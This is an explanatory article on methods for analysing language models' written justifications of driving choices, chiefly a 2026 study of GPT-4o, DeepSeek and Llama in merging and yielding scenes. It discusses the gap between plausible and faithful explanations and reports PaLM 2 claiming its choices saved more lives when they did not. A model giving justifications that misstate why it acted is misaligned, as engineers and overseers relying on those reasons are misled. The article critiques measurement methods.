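# Thematic analysis of language models' justifications for driving decisions

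## What a justification can and cannot show

Large language models learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Several research groups now use them to decide whether a self-driving car should merge, yield, overtake or wait. A model can also write out reasons for its choice, and this text is its justification. In thematic analysis, researchers give a model hundreds or thousands of traffic situations, collect its justifications, and sort the reasons into themes such as safety, surrounding traffic or the urgency of the passenger's trip. They hope to learn which considerations the model weighs.

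Suppose a prompt puts a language model in control of a car that is about to merge onto a freeway in the rain, with a passenger who is late for work. The model can choose one of three options. "Merge Forcefully" means accelerating into the main lane even if the traffic there must brake hard. "Merge Cooperatively" means signalling, moving into position and seeing whether the freeway driver makes room. "Wait" means deliberately slowing down and merging behind the other vehicle. The model chooses "Wait" and adds that safety matters more than arriving on time when the road is wet. This remark shows that the model produces statements about safety in this situation, but it does not by itself show that the rain, or anything resembling a concern for safety, affected the choice.

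The scene and its options come from Bao, Zhao and Li (2026). *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior* presented four everyday traffic scenes to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The prompts varied in their factors, which are features of the situation such as the weather, the gap in traffic and the passenger's urgency. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices and separately sorted the justifications into themes. In the merging scene, rain moved the choices towards waiting and urgency moved them towards forcing the merge, so a wet road and a hurried passenger have opposing effects when they appear in the same prompt. Earlier studies of language models as drivers had mostly posed rare moral dilemmas in which the car must harm someone. The tendencies found are specific to the three models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, and do not describe current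 systems. The study is useful here because it includes both the models' choices and their justifications for the same situations.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

A model that answers "Wait" does not specify how hard to brake, when to start, or where in the lane the car should be. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for driving automation, separates strategic functions such as choosing a destination from tactical ones such as planning a manoeuvre, and both from operational ones, which include steering, accelerating and decelerating. The merging options, including "Wait", are tactical.

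Engineers have practical reasons for stopping there. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning*, call it impractical for a language model to produce trajectories or control parameters directly, because of the precision, safety and timing that control demands. An early design by Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageMPC*, shows how the work can be split. GPT-3.5 makes a decision every few seconds, while a conventional controller computes acceleration and steering at a much higher rate. The controller looks for the cheapest sequence of actions over a short stretch of future time, where

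total cost = cost of leaving the reference path + cost of the action + cost of unsafe distances to other vehicles.

The action cost grows as the car departs from the action the language model suggested. Since language models handle exact numbers poorly, the model picks a range for acceleration and steering, and the controller uses the midpoint as the suggestion. The model also picks the cost weights from a prepared pool. At a left turn with oncoming traffic, it can suggest stopping and weight that suggestion heavily, so the controller waits even though the reference path continues through the intersection.

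In Chen and colleagues' system, the language model writes some reasoning, then a short sequence of directives (LEFT, RIGHT or KEEP) and a driving style that sets a reference speed. A path-search program favors steps that carry out the current directive and heavily penalizes steps that contradict it. It does not forbid those steps, so the planner can still depart from a directive that conflicts with road geometry or safety. A controller works out throttle and steering only after this planning.

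Other systems use a different vocabulary for the same layer. In *KnowDiffuser* (2026), the language model selects a "meta-action" that combines a speed intention with a direction. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and outputs both language and a planned vehicle motion. Each of that model's meta-actions, such as "Decelerate" or "Left Lane Change", covers a stated part of the next 6.4 seconds.

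Even a perfectly honest justification could explain only the directive, not how the vehicle then moves. *DriveMA* (2026) warns that the trajectory a driving model predicts may fail to carry out the model's stated decision, even when that decision is correct. Bao and colleagues raise a related difficulty about their own options. If a planner tones down a forceful merge to keep a minimum distance, the resulting behaviour reflects the planner's safety rules and no longer the language model. Because their models did not drive and each answered one written description of a single moment, the justification is at most an account of why the answer was "Wait".

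### Thematic analysis

The method for sorting such accounts comes from research on people. Braun and Clarke (2006), in *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, define thematic analysis as a method for "identifying, analysing and reporting patterns (themes) within data". The analyst begins by attaching labels, called codes, to short stretches of text that seem to matter. In one of their examples, an interviewee explains why she has not got round to changing her name, and they code the passage as "Talked about with partner" and "Too much hassle to change name". The analyst then groups codes into themes, which are broader patterns that bear on the research question. In the merging case, an analyst might code remarks about braking distance on a wet road separately from remarks about hitting a truck, and place both codes under the theme of safety.

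Braun and Clarke describe six phases: getting to know the material, coding it, grouping codes into candidate themes, checking those themes against the extracts and the whole data set, defining and naming them, and writing the report. Analysts move back and forth between the phases. They choose what counts as a theme, so Braun and Clarke object to the common phrase that themes "emerge" from data.

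In inductive thematic analysis, an analyst codes the text without a prepared frame and may find a theme nobody planned for, such as courtesy towards the freeway driver. In what Braun and Clarke call theoretical thematic analysis, she starts with a question and codes for the themes that bear on it. Studies of model justifications tend towards the theoretical kind and often use a codebook, a list of themes with rules for assigning them. Bao and colleagues chose six themes in advance and had a classifier mark which of them each justification contained. A fixed list lets researchers compare every model on the same themes, and a program can apply it to more text than people would be willing to read, but it misses any theme that isn't on the list.

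Four of the six themes (environmental conditions, surrounding traffic, ego vehicle state and occupant urgency) have the same names as the groups of factors that the experimenters varied in the prompts. Braun and Clarke wrote that some of the worst thematic analyses they had read simply presented the interview questions as themes. The overlap is more defensible here, because comparing a model's justifications with its choices requires matching categories. Still, a high count for surrounding traffic may partly reflect how much of the prompt described traffic.

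Braun and Clarke argue that a theme matters if it captures something relevant to the research question, and that more instances do not necessarily make it more important. In Clarke's study of 26 television talk shows, the six key themes each appeared in between two and 22 shows. A percentage for "safety" measures how often safety comes up in the justifications, and it takes further argument to show how much weight safety carries.

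Thematic analysis alone cannot establish that a language model's justification reflects why it made a driving decision. An analyst can code the surface meaning of a text or look for its underlying assumptions, but both approaches rely on the text. Braun and Clarke acknowledge that researchers who infer people's motives from interviews assume a fairly simple relation between language and experience, and it is in doubt whether such a relation holds for a language model.

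### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system with a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text about each decision. This training makes the text sound more like a person's explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that the text reports what the rest of the system did. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, see a similar problem in driving models that learn from people's explanations of driving videos, because people wrote those explanations afterwards, from the behaviour they could see.

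Human ratings of a justification measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Most drivers would presumably say that the justification for the wet freeway makes sense. But if the model had picked "Wait" because it was the last option on the list, the sentence about safety would read the same, and drivers would still approve of it. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of quality as a test of faithfulness because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

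Usefulness is also a poor test of whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because its explanations look more convincing when the answer is correct, but the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached that answer.

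An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that does not describe how the model arrived at it. For driving models, engineers are among the people at risk of being misled. If a model's justifications keep citing rain, an engineer may conclude that the model drives more carefully in rain and test that less thoroughly than she should.

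Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, and they think collecting counterexamples is unproductive. They would rather ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, a model's justifications might reflect its decision process well when it merges and poorly when it follows a cyclist.

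### Three claims about the same sentence

Someone who reads the justification from the model that waited in the rain may conclude that the model mentions rain, that rain changes what it chooses, and that its stated reason helped produce the choice. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The statement that a model mentions rain is a claim about text. To support it, a researcher needs a sample of justifications and a reliable way of coding them. The researcher measures stated influence, which is how often the justifications present a factor as a reason for the choice. A justification can mention a factor without giving it as a reason. For example, "Although the passenger is late, waiting is safer" mentions urgency as a consideration outweighed by safety, but a coder who looks only for the topic will count it together with "the passenger is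 late, so merge now".

Whether rain changes the choice is a question about behaviour, and a researcher could answer it after deleting every justification. She needs counterfactual prompts: copies of a prompt in which one factor changes and the rest stays as it was. For the merging case the measured influence of rain on waiting is

P("Wait" | rain, all else equal) − P("Wait" | sun, all else equal).

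One answer to each prompt is not enough, because a model that samples its words with some randomness can answer the same prompt differently each time. The researcher can repeat each prompt many times, or vary all the factors at once over many prompts and estimate each factor's effect statistically, as Bao and colleagues did.

A null result on a single prompt also doesn't show that the removed factor has no influence. Suppose a prompt describes rain, darkness and a slippery road. Removing the rain may leave the answer at "Wait" because darkness and a slippery road are enough to produce it, even if adding rain would change the answer for a dry road at noon. Tests that erase the supposedly important part of an input and check whether the decision changes have the same weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption that parts of an input contribute independently, which they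 decline to endorse.

It is harder to show that the written reason helped produce the choice. In the opening example, the model cited safety, which is not one of the factors. An experimenter can remove the rain or widen the gap in traffic, but she can't remove safety from the prompt in the same way. She has to vary the factors that make waiting safer and check whether the choices change as a concern for safety would predict. If the choices don't change at all, that is strong evidence against the justification. If they change as predicted, that supports the justification but doesn't rule out another explanation. The word "rain" may prompt both cautious answers and remarks about safety because it tends to appear alongside cautious language in the model's training text. Rain would then measurably influence the choices and be mentioned often, even though the stated concern for safety had no effect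 on them.

To learn more, a researcher has to test the reason itself, and how she can do that depends on when the model writes it. If the justification comes before the choice, she can edit it, let the model continue from the altered text, and see whether the choice follows the edit. A justification that comes after the choice cannot have caused it, but may still be an accurate report. She can check its consistency by seeing whether the model gives similar reasons for similar choices in similar situations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this kind of check better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, since one clear inconsistency counts against an explanation, while a proof would require an enormous number of cases.

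Suryana and colleagues add human reasons to the prompt and compare the model's decision with the one it makes without them. If the decision changes, that is good evidence that the model responds to such reasons when someone supplies them. It does not show whether the reasons the model writes itself have the same effect.

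## Measuring which factors change a model's choice

To estimate the effects of rain and the other factors, Bao and colleagues collected 1,500 answers for each of four scenes. In one, the car is merging onto a freeway, as in the opening example. In another, it is already on the freeway and another vehicle is trying to merge. In the third, it is behind a cyclist in a shared lane, and in the fourth, it is in front of a crosswalk with a pedestrian nearby.

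Every scene offers an aggressive, a neutral and a conservative option. The aggressive option favours the car's own progress, and the conservative one favours safety and the other road users. On the freeway, the car can refuse to yield, signal that it will not yield but back off if the other driver insists, or make room in advance. Behind the cyclist, it can honk lightly and overtake, edge closer to see how the cyclist responds, or stay behind. At the crosswalk, it can keep its speed, slow down but keep rolling, or almost stop to let the pedestrian cross.

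The factors include the weather, daylight, the road surface, the space available, the types, speeds and positions of the vehicles, and three levels of passenger urgency (none, late for work, medical emergency). For each scene, the researchers listed every possible combination of its factors and drew 1,500 at random. Rainy and sunny cases therefore contain a similar mix of traffic and passengers, so a difference in the model's choices between them is most likely due to the rain. The sample can also include implausible combinations, such as rain on a dry road.

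The researchers divided the cases among three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Llama 3.1-405B) and three prompt languages (English, Chinese and French), so each combination of model and language received about 167 cases. They sent each case in a separate call, so the model had no memory of earlier ones. They set the temperature to 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the model's choice of words. Because the model answered each case only once, the data cannot show how often it would answer the same prompt differently.

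### The ordered logit model

The three options have an order but no measurable distance between them. Nobody can say whether waiting is twice as cautious as merging cooperatively. Bao and colleagues therefore used an ordered logit model, a regression for choices of this kind. It assumes that each choice depends on a hidden score for caution,

y* = αx + ε,

where x holds the factors in the prompt, α holds a coefficient for each factor, and ε is random variation that follows a logistic distribution. Two thresholds, ψ1 and ψ2, cut the scale into three parts. A score below ψ1 gives the aggressive option, a score above ψ2 gives the conservative one, and anything in between gives the neutral one. The probability of option k is

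P(k) = Λ(ψk − αx) − Λ(ψk−1 − αx), with Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

where ψ0 is minus infinity and ψ3 is plus infinity. (The article prints ψ2 as infinite, presumably a slip, because three options need two finite thresholds.)

A fitting program searches for the coefficients and thresholds that make the observed choices most probable. A positive coefficient means the factor shifts choices towards the conservative end. The score summarises the choices, and a good fit is not evidence that a language model computes anything like it.

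Before fitting, the researchers standardised the factors. Each then has an average of zero, and its coefficient describes a change of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread. In a merging case with every factor at its average, αx is zero. The first threshold is −2.195, so the chance of "Merge Forcefully" is

Λ(−2.195) = 1 / (1 + e^2.195) ≈ 0.10.

The coefficient for urgency is −1.982. If urgency rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, the chance becomes

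Λ(−2.195 + 1.982) = Λ(−0.213) ≈ 0.45.

If the three levels of urgency are about equally common, one standard deviation is roughly four fifths of a step, where a step is the difference between a passenger with time to spare and one who is late for work.

No actual prompt has average values for every factor, since each one describes either rain or sun, for example. Across the actual prompts, the models forced the merge 27% of the time. This is higher than the 10% chance at average values because sun or urgency can raise the chance far above 10%, while rain or a relaxed situation can lower it by at most ten points.

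A marginal effect expresses a coefficient as a change in probability. Bao and colleagues raised and lowered a factor by a tiny amount in every case, computed how fast the probability changed, and averaged these slopes over all 1,500 cases. The average effect of urgency on the probability of a forceful merge is +0.189 per standard deviation. Because it is based on tiny changes, this average can badly understate the effect of a large one. The probability rose more in the worked example, by 35 percentage points, because the curve is fairly flat near 10% and steepens toward 50%.

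For a factor with two values, the published marginal effect has to be doubled to get the full change from one value to the other. Rain has a marginal effect of +0.311 on waiting per standard deviation, but about half the cases are rainy, so going from sun to rain is a change of two standard deviations. The researchers put the full change at approximately twice the marginal effect, which would be about 60 percentage points.

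Computing the chance of "Wait" in the average case is more error-prone because it depends on the second threshold, which some software does not print directly. The Python statistics package statsmodels leaves the first threshold unchanged but stores each later one as the logarithm of its distance from the previous one. Debian's *ordinal_regression.py*, a worked example for the package, converts the stored values to the actual thresholds.

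The yielding results suggest that the published tables may follow this convention. If the second threshold of 1.030 is taken literally, the chance of yielding proactively in the average case is 26%, but the models did so in 63% of all cases. If 1.030 is a logarithm, the threshold is −1.19 and the chance is 77%, which fits the observed 63% much better. It would be sensible to check the paper's public code before calculating probabilities for the neutral or conservative options.

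### Which factors moved the choices

The table gives some of the coefficients that Bao and colleagues estimated, per standard deviation. Positive numbers mean more conservative choices.

| Factor | Merging | Yielding | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +2.79 | +3.34 | +4.22 |
| Night | +1.02 | +1.14 | +1.63 |
| Slippery road | +0.81 | +0.62 | +0.68 |
| Passenger urgency | −1.98 | −2.03 | −1.90 |
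| Own car is an emergency vehicle | −1.36 | −1.44 | −2.20 |
| More space ahead | −0.43 | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o rather than DeepSeek or Llama | +2.48 | +0.87 | +3.65 |

Rain has the largest coefficient in all three scenes. In the merging scene, with everything else at its average, the estimated chance of a forceful merge is about 65% in the sun and under 1% in the rain. Going from no urgency to a medical emergency shifts the score slightly less than rain does.

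The marginal effects on waiting in the merging scene are +0.311 for rain, +0.113 for night and +0.090 for a slippery road. Rain reduces visibility, which justifies some extra caution, but on physical grounds the slippery road might matter more because tyre grip limits how quickly a car can brake. The random draw set the weather and the state of the road separately, so rain's larger effect does not come from rainy prompts mentioning slippery roads more often. It fits a learned association with the word "rain" at least as well as a calculation of risk.

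The geometry of the merge had little influence. An extra standard deviation of space ahead made a forceful merge more likely by 0.041, and a better arrival time relative to the other vehicle made waiting less likely by 0.018. The final regression for this scene has no separate term for any vehicle's speed, which enters only through the arrival times. The researchers considered dropping every factor without a statistically significant effect.

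A forceful merge became more likely by 0.130 when the car itself was an emergency vehicle, and waiting became more likely by 0.045 when an emergency vehicle was in the main lane. The prompts specified only the type of vehicle, not whether its lights or siren were on. In a preliminary test, adding active lights and sirens did not materially change the responses, although a human driver would probably distinguish an ambulance with its siren on from one returning to its garage.

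Weather and urgency had similar effects when the car was on the freeway and had to decide whether to yield. The models were more likely to make room in advance for a faster merging vehicle, but only by 0.020. The tables also show that having nobody behind the car had opposite effects in the two scenes, which the article does not discuss. The models merged a little more forcefully in the merging scene (coefficient −0.145) but yielded more readily in the yielding scene (+0.613). This is sensible, because slowing down to let someone in is safer when no one is following.

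The models chose the conservative option in 75% of cases when behind the cyclist, compared with 41% when merging. A child on the bicycle raised the probability of staying behind by 0.040, and a cyclist in the middle of the lane raised it by 0.017. Rain has a larger coefficient here than in the merging scene but raises the probability of the conservative option less, by about 0.24 compared with 0.311, because most choices behind the cyclist were already conservative. The 0.24 follows from the ordered logit model, in which each factor's average marginal effect on a given option within one scene equals its coefficient times a constant shared by all factors. That constant is about 0.057 for staying behind the cyclist.

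GPT-4o was the more cautious model in all three regressions, with marginal effects of +0.276 on waiting and +0.208 on staying behind the cyclist. Bao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training may explain this, but note that they cannot observe how the companies trained their models.

The language of the prompt also affected the models' choices. Compared with English, Chinese prompts raised the probability of a forceful merge by 0.055 and French prompts by 0.069. English prompts raised the probability of staying behind the cyclist by 0.035. Developers may do most of their safety training in English, models may split text in different languages into units of different sizes, or French texts may reflect a more assertive driving culture. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

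They checked whether translation had made the options sound more forceful. Back-translation into English closely matched the original prompts, and an assessment of tone found no difference in command strength, politeness or negotiation framing. They conclude that the models respond to the prompt language itself. The back-translation is weak support for this, because a blunt French phrase can be translated back into an ordinary English one, so the conclusion depends mostly on the tone assessment.

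The models' choices at the crosswalk varied so little that a regression had almost nothing to explain. GPT-4o and Llama always chose to approach slowly and gauge what the pedestrian would do. DeepSeek made that choice 1,428 times, the aggressive choice 17 times and the conservative choice 55 times. The researchers tested an open-ended version to check whether the wording of the options had caused this, and the results were broadly consistent.

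They think that concern for the pedestrian's safety overrode everything else. If so, more models would probably have chosen the most protective option, which was to slow sharply or stop. With a pedestrian present, the models avoided the aggressive option but hardly ever chose the conservative one. They did choose the conservative option in most of the yielding cases, where no pedestrian was present. Slowing down while watching the pedestrian may instead have seemed a suitable answer whatever the details of the case.

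### Limits of the estimates

The ordered logit model assumes that each factor has the same coefficient at both thresholds. For example, rain must have the same effect on the odds of choosing a forceful merge over the two milder options as on the odds of choosing either of the two bolder options over waiting. A Brant test checks this assumption by estimating the two comparisons separately and comparing their coefficients. The assumption failed the test in all three scenes.

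Bao and colleagues kept the statistical model because the options are ordered by design. They also report that every effect kept its direction and significance when they re-estimated the statistical models without the ordering restriction. This is good evidence that rain makes the language models more cautious, but weaker evidence for the sizes of the effects, including the 10% and 45% in the worked example, because a single coefficient may average two quite different ones.

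The regressions also assume that all three language models respond equally to each factor. They allow GPT-4o to be more cautious overall, but include only one coefficient for rain. An engineer choosing between the models therefore cannot tell from the results whether GPT-4o reacted to rain more strongly than Llama did.

In the cyclist scene, the coefficient of +3.65 compares GPT-4o with a reference group that combines DeepSeek and Llama, two models that behaved very differently. Llama always chose to stay behind the cyclist, at least in the English-language responses that the researchers charted, while DeepSeek's choices varied the most. The coefficient therefore does not show that GPT-4o was more cautious than Llama, and the article's general description of Llama as more assertive does not hold in this scene.

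All prompts in a language share one template. The researchers acknowledge that other wording could change how often the models choose each option. They expect this to matter less for comparisons between models and scenes, since the wording is the same throughout. However, a factor's effect could also depend on the wording.

Some of the published numbers contradict each other. According to the text, Chinese prompts made the conservative option in the yielding scene more likely than French prompts did, by 0.075. But the table's coefficient for Chinese is −1.756, which would make that option less likely. In the same table, English has a coefficient of 0.853 and a marginal effect of 0.085, so a coefficient of −1.756 should correspond to a marginal effect of about −0.17.

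If the table is right, Chinese prompts produced the most aggressive choices in this scene, which contradicts the abstract's claim that French had the strongest effect. The confidence intervals for Chinese and French overlap in the merging scene, so that scene does not show which language had the stronger effect. English prompts produced the most cautious choices whichever number is correct.

DeepSeek's choices at the crosswalk add up to 1,500, the total number of cases in the scene. Yet the researchers say they divided each scene's cases among the models, which would give DeepSeek about 500. Either this scene had a different design or one of the descriptions is wrong.

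In the cyclist scene, the text also seems to attribute a 0.105 increase in the likelihood of overtaking to the wrong factor. It credits an emergency vehicle behind the car, but the coefficients imply about 0.02 for that factor and 0.105 for the car itself being an emergency vehicle. The journal accepted the article in August 2026 and released it as "Just Accepted", so a final version may still correct these points.

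### Merging with newer models

A written description of one moment leaves out what happens after the choice. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested later models in a simulated merge that unfolds over time. The models were OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025 and also no longer current. Two cars approach a merge point where neither has right of way, and separate copies of the same model control them. Once a second, each copy receives the speeds and distances, chooses to merge first or yield, writes two or three sentences of reasons, and plans its acceleration for the next four seconds. The simulator carries out the first second of the plan before the next query.

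People had already driven the same 11 starting situations in an earlier experiment. This allowed the researchers to fit one regression to people and models alike:

logit P(left car merges first) = β0 + β1h + β2Δv.

Here logit is the logarithm of the odds, h is the left car's projected lead at the merge point, and Δv is its initial speed advantage. People were more likely to go first with a longer lead (coefficient 1.11) and, for a given lead, less likely to go first in the faster car (−3.30). The model o3 had the same coefficient as people for the lead but no significant response to speed (−0.57). Gemini responded less strongly to the lead (0.50) and, unlike people, was more likely to go first in the faster car for a given lead (+2.12).

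In both experiments the language models made poor or little use of the vehicles' speed, though neither result is a direct check on the older models. Gemini's coefficients describe only 82 of its 110 runs. Mohammad and colleagues excluded the other 28, which ended in collisions, from the regression, so the estimates leave out the cases in which it was never settled which car would go first. People collided in 2.83% of trials and left an average gap of 3.85 metres, while o3 never collided and left an average gap of 9.28 metres.

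These collisions support Bao and colleagues' recommendation that real vehicles have a deterministic safety layer that allows an action only if the resulting state is verifiably safe, whichever language model proposes it.

In the merging simulation, Mohammad and colleagues also removed one part of the prompt at a time. Without the instruction to reassess the situation periodically, o3's decision about who merges first no longer depended on the projected lead. Without its previous acceleration plan, o3 acquired the human-like response to speed, but the same removal disrupted Gemini's human-like pattern of speed changes. Each altered prompt had only 55 runs, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, they suggest that a factor's measured influence depends on both the model and the prompt, and that the coefficient for rain might differ under another template.

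### Weights inferred from crash dilemmas

The researchers who earlier posed moral dilemmas to language models took their scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, generated 50,000 of these scenarios by randomly varying features such as age, species, the number of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

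Takemoto uses the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability of sparing a group when one feature changes, say from pets to humans, while the others vary at random. Like the marginal effects for rain and urgency, it is a change in probability. But it is calculated by comparing proportions directly, without a hidden score or thresholds, so it does not rely on the assumption that failed the Brant test. Bao and colleagues also drew their cases at random, so they could have reported the same kind of comparison.

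bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the work to 52 models. Many agreed with people about which group to spare but had much stronger preferences. GPT-4o, for example, favoured pedestrians over passengers with an effect above 0.5, compared with 0.1 for people, and its preference for people who obeyed the law was 0.8 compared with 0.4.

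Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from favouring passengers (an effect of −0.7) to favouring pedestrians (+0.7) between two versions. A reversal this large is a good reason to apply the coefficients from the everyday scenes only to the model versions that produced them.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 model configurations and estimated that a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance from average human preferences in these dilemmas by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to human preferences, especially among the smaller models. But such models do not necessarily merge as people do. For example, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before answering, and neither showed the human response to speed under the standard prompt.

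In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) presented 13,122 choices between saving pedestrians and saving passengers to GPT-4 series models and Mistral-Large. The choices covered every combination of the factor values they had selected. A binary logit model showed that age, gender and the estimated number of deaths significantly affected GPT-4's decisions.

They also analysed the choices with decision trees, which divide cases by one condition after another. A tree can show, for instance, that age matters only when both outcomes would kill the same number of people. The published regressions for the everyday scenes would miss such a rule because they give each factor one effect regardless of the others.

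These studies mainly analysed choices, but in the 2023 experiment Takemoto also asked PaLM 2, a Google model, to justify some of its unusual choices. When PaLM 2 spared the less fit of two equally large groups, many of its justifications were "Because this will result in the death of fewer people". It gave the same reason after sparing the smaller of two groups, although more people died as a result. A researcher who sorted these justifications into themes would find saving lives among the most frequent, even though PaLM 2 had a slight preference for saving fewer people across all the scenarios.

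## Sorting justifications into themes

The everyday driving scenes produced 6,000 justifications in three languages, which Bao and colleagues sorted with a program. Their theme results cover only the English prompts, so they draw on about 167 justifications per model in each scene. PaLM 2 often gave the same reason in the same words, which makes that reason easy to count.

### From a justification to its labels

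Each language model gave its chosen option and a justification in a fixed format. The researchers passed the justifications to bart-large-mnli, a much smaller language model from Facebook that specialises in natural language inference. This is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "A truck is braking hard in the main lane" entails the hypothesis "A vehicle is slowing down", contradicts "The main lane is empty", and neither entails nor contradicts "The truck driver is tired".

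To code justifications this way, a researcher writes a hypothesis for each theme, such as "This text is about safety". If the classifier finds that a justification, used as the premise, entails the hypothesis, she records that theme. The method is called "zero-shot" because the classifier needs no training on hand-labelled driving justifications.

Bao and colleagues added safety and mobility to the four themes named after groups of factors in the prompts. Mobility concerns making progress and keeping traffic moving. They counted a theme as present when its entailment score exceeded 0.5, and one justification could contain several themes.

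Suppose a model writes, "The passenger is late, but the road is wet and a truck is close, so waiting is safer." The classifier might give these invented scores: 0.91 for environmental conditions, 0.88 for surrounding traffic, 0.35 for the state of the car, 0.83 for passenger urgency, 0.97 for safety and 0.52 for mobility. The justification then counts once for every theme except the state of the car. Mobility counts as much as safety, even though its score was barely high enough to be included.

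The scores don't have to add up to 1, because the classifier tests each hypothesis separately. Bao and colleagues call this "multi-label mode", which is also a setting in the standard Hugging Face program for zero-shot coding. That program ignores the probability that the premise leaves the hypothesis open, and compares only entailment with contradiction. If they used it, a theme could be counted in a justification that hardly touches on it. For example, if the classifier gives a probability of 0.06 to entailment, 0.04 to contradiction and 0.90 to neither, the score is

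0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60,

and the theme counts as present.

The wording of the hypotheses also matters, but the article does not give it. The justification about the late passenger entails "This text mentions the passenger's urgency" but not "The passenger's urgency is a reason for the decision", because the model waited despite the urgency. Only the second wording comes close to measuring stated influence.

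### From labels to shares

The researchers next grouped the justifications by model and chosen option. Within each scene and model, they kept only as many justifications for each option as were available for the rarest one. They added up the labels for each theme and divided by the total number of labels in the group, so the six themes' shares sum to 100%.

In this example with invented numbers, a model forces the merge in 40 of its 167 English cases, merges cooperatively in 60 and waits in 67. Down-sampling leaves 40 justifications for each option. The table shows how many of the 40 justifications for forcing the merge, and of the 40 for waiting, contain each theme.

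| Theme (invented numbers) | Forced merge: justifications | Forced merge: share | Waiting: justifications | Waiting: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental conditions | 20 | 10.0% | 28 | 20.6% |
| Surrounding traffic | 40 | 20.0% | 34 | 25.0% |
| State of the car | 34 | 17.0% | 14 | 10.3% |
| Passenger urgency | 36 | 18.0% | 8 | 5.9% |
| Safety | 34 | 17.0% | 34 | 25.0% |
| Mobility | 36 | 18.0% | 18 | 13.2% |
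| Total labels | 200 | 100% | 136 | 100% |

Safety appears in 34 of 40 justifications in both groups, but its share of all theme mentions rises from 17% to 25% when the model waits. The share for surrounding traffic also rises, even though fewer justifications mention it. Both shares rise because the model says less about urgency, mobility and the state of the car. Reporting the percentage of justifications that mention safety, which is 85% in both groups, would have shown no change.

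This makes one published result for the merging scene hard to interpret. When DeepSeek waited, safety and surrounding traffic each had a share of 21.2%, and Bao and colleagues describe its attention as shifting away from urgency. If the model never mentioned urgency and mentioned the other five themes equally often, each would have a share of 20%. DeepSeek may therefore have mentioned safety no more often when it waited than when it forced the merge.

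Other differences are even smaller. When GPT-4o forced the merge, the researchers found an emphasis on surrounding traffic (17.3%), safety (17.3%) and passenger urgency (17.0%), but an even split among six themes would give each 16.7%. In a group with 200 labels, the difference between 17.3% and an even share is little more than one label. The article gives no confidence intervals for the shares, so readers cannot tell whether another sample of justifications would show the same emphasis.

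The remaining three themes together account for 48.4%. If the three themes the researchers name are the largest, neither mobility nor the state of the car can exceed 17.0%, so environmental conditions must account for at least 14.4%. GPT-4o's justifications were spread almost evenly across the themes.

A profile can be flat because the model mentions all six themes in every justification, or because it mentions each of them rarely but equally often. The classifier may also be so permissive that it finds every theme in almost every justification. The shares would be the same in all three cases. Raw counts would distinguish the first two, but only a person who read the justifications could rule out the third.

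Down-sampling does little to help, because dividing by the number of labels in a group already removes the effect of the group's size. Discarding justifications mainly makes the shares less precise. For example, GPT-4o forced the merge less often than the other models. If it did so in only ten English cases, its shares for waiting and for cooperative merging would also be based on ten justifications each, however many were available.

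Grouping justifications by choice also mixes different prompts. Because urgency made a forced merge more likely, the forced merges include more prompts with an urgent passenger. A model that merely repeated facts from its prompt would therefore mention urgency more often when it forced the merge. It would be fairer to use only prompts in which the passenger is late for work, and compare how often the model mentions the delay when it waits and when it merges.

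The share of justifications that mention a theme counts dismissed reasons the same as decisive ones, even with the right prompts and perfect labels. Researchers need an additional code for whether the model acted on each reason it mentioned.

### Themes in the four scenes

The clearest pattern in the merging scene is that environmental conditions made up a small share of the justifications for forced and cooperative merges. DeepSeek's and Llama's justifications for forced merges focused more on surrounding traffic, the state of the car and either mobility or safety, at around 18% each. For cooperative merges, GPT-4o's shares were about even, while the state of the car had a relatively small share in DeepSeek's justifications, as did mobility in Llama's.

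The weather and the road also received little attention when the car was already on the freeway and the decision was whether to yield. Depending on the option, the share of environmental conditions ranged from 2.7% to 15.8% for DeepSeek, from 4.4% to 12.9% for Llama and from 9.4% to 15.6% for GPT-4o. All of these values are below an even share of 16.7%. Rounding can't explain a value as low as 2.7%, but it could still rest on a small number of justifications.

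When the models refused to yield, GPT-4o and Llama spread their labels fairly evenly over the other five themes, and DeepSeek emphasized urgency less. When they made room in advance, all three emphasized urgency and the state of the car less, and safety and surrounding traffic more. As in the invented example, the increased emphasis on safety and traffic could follow from the decreased emphasis on the other two themes.

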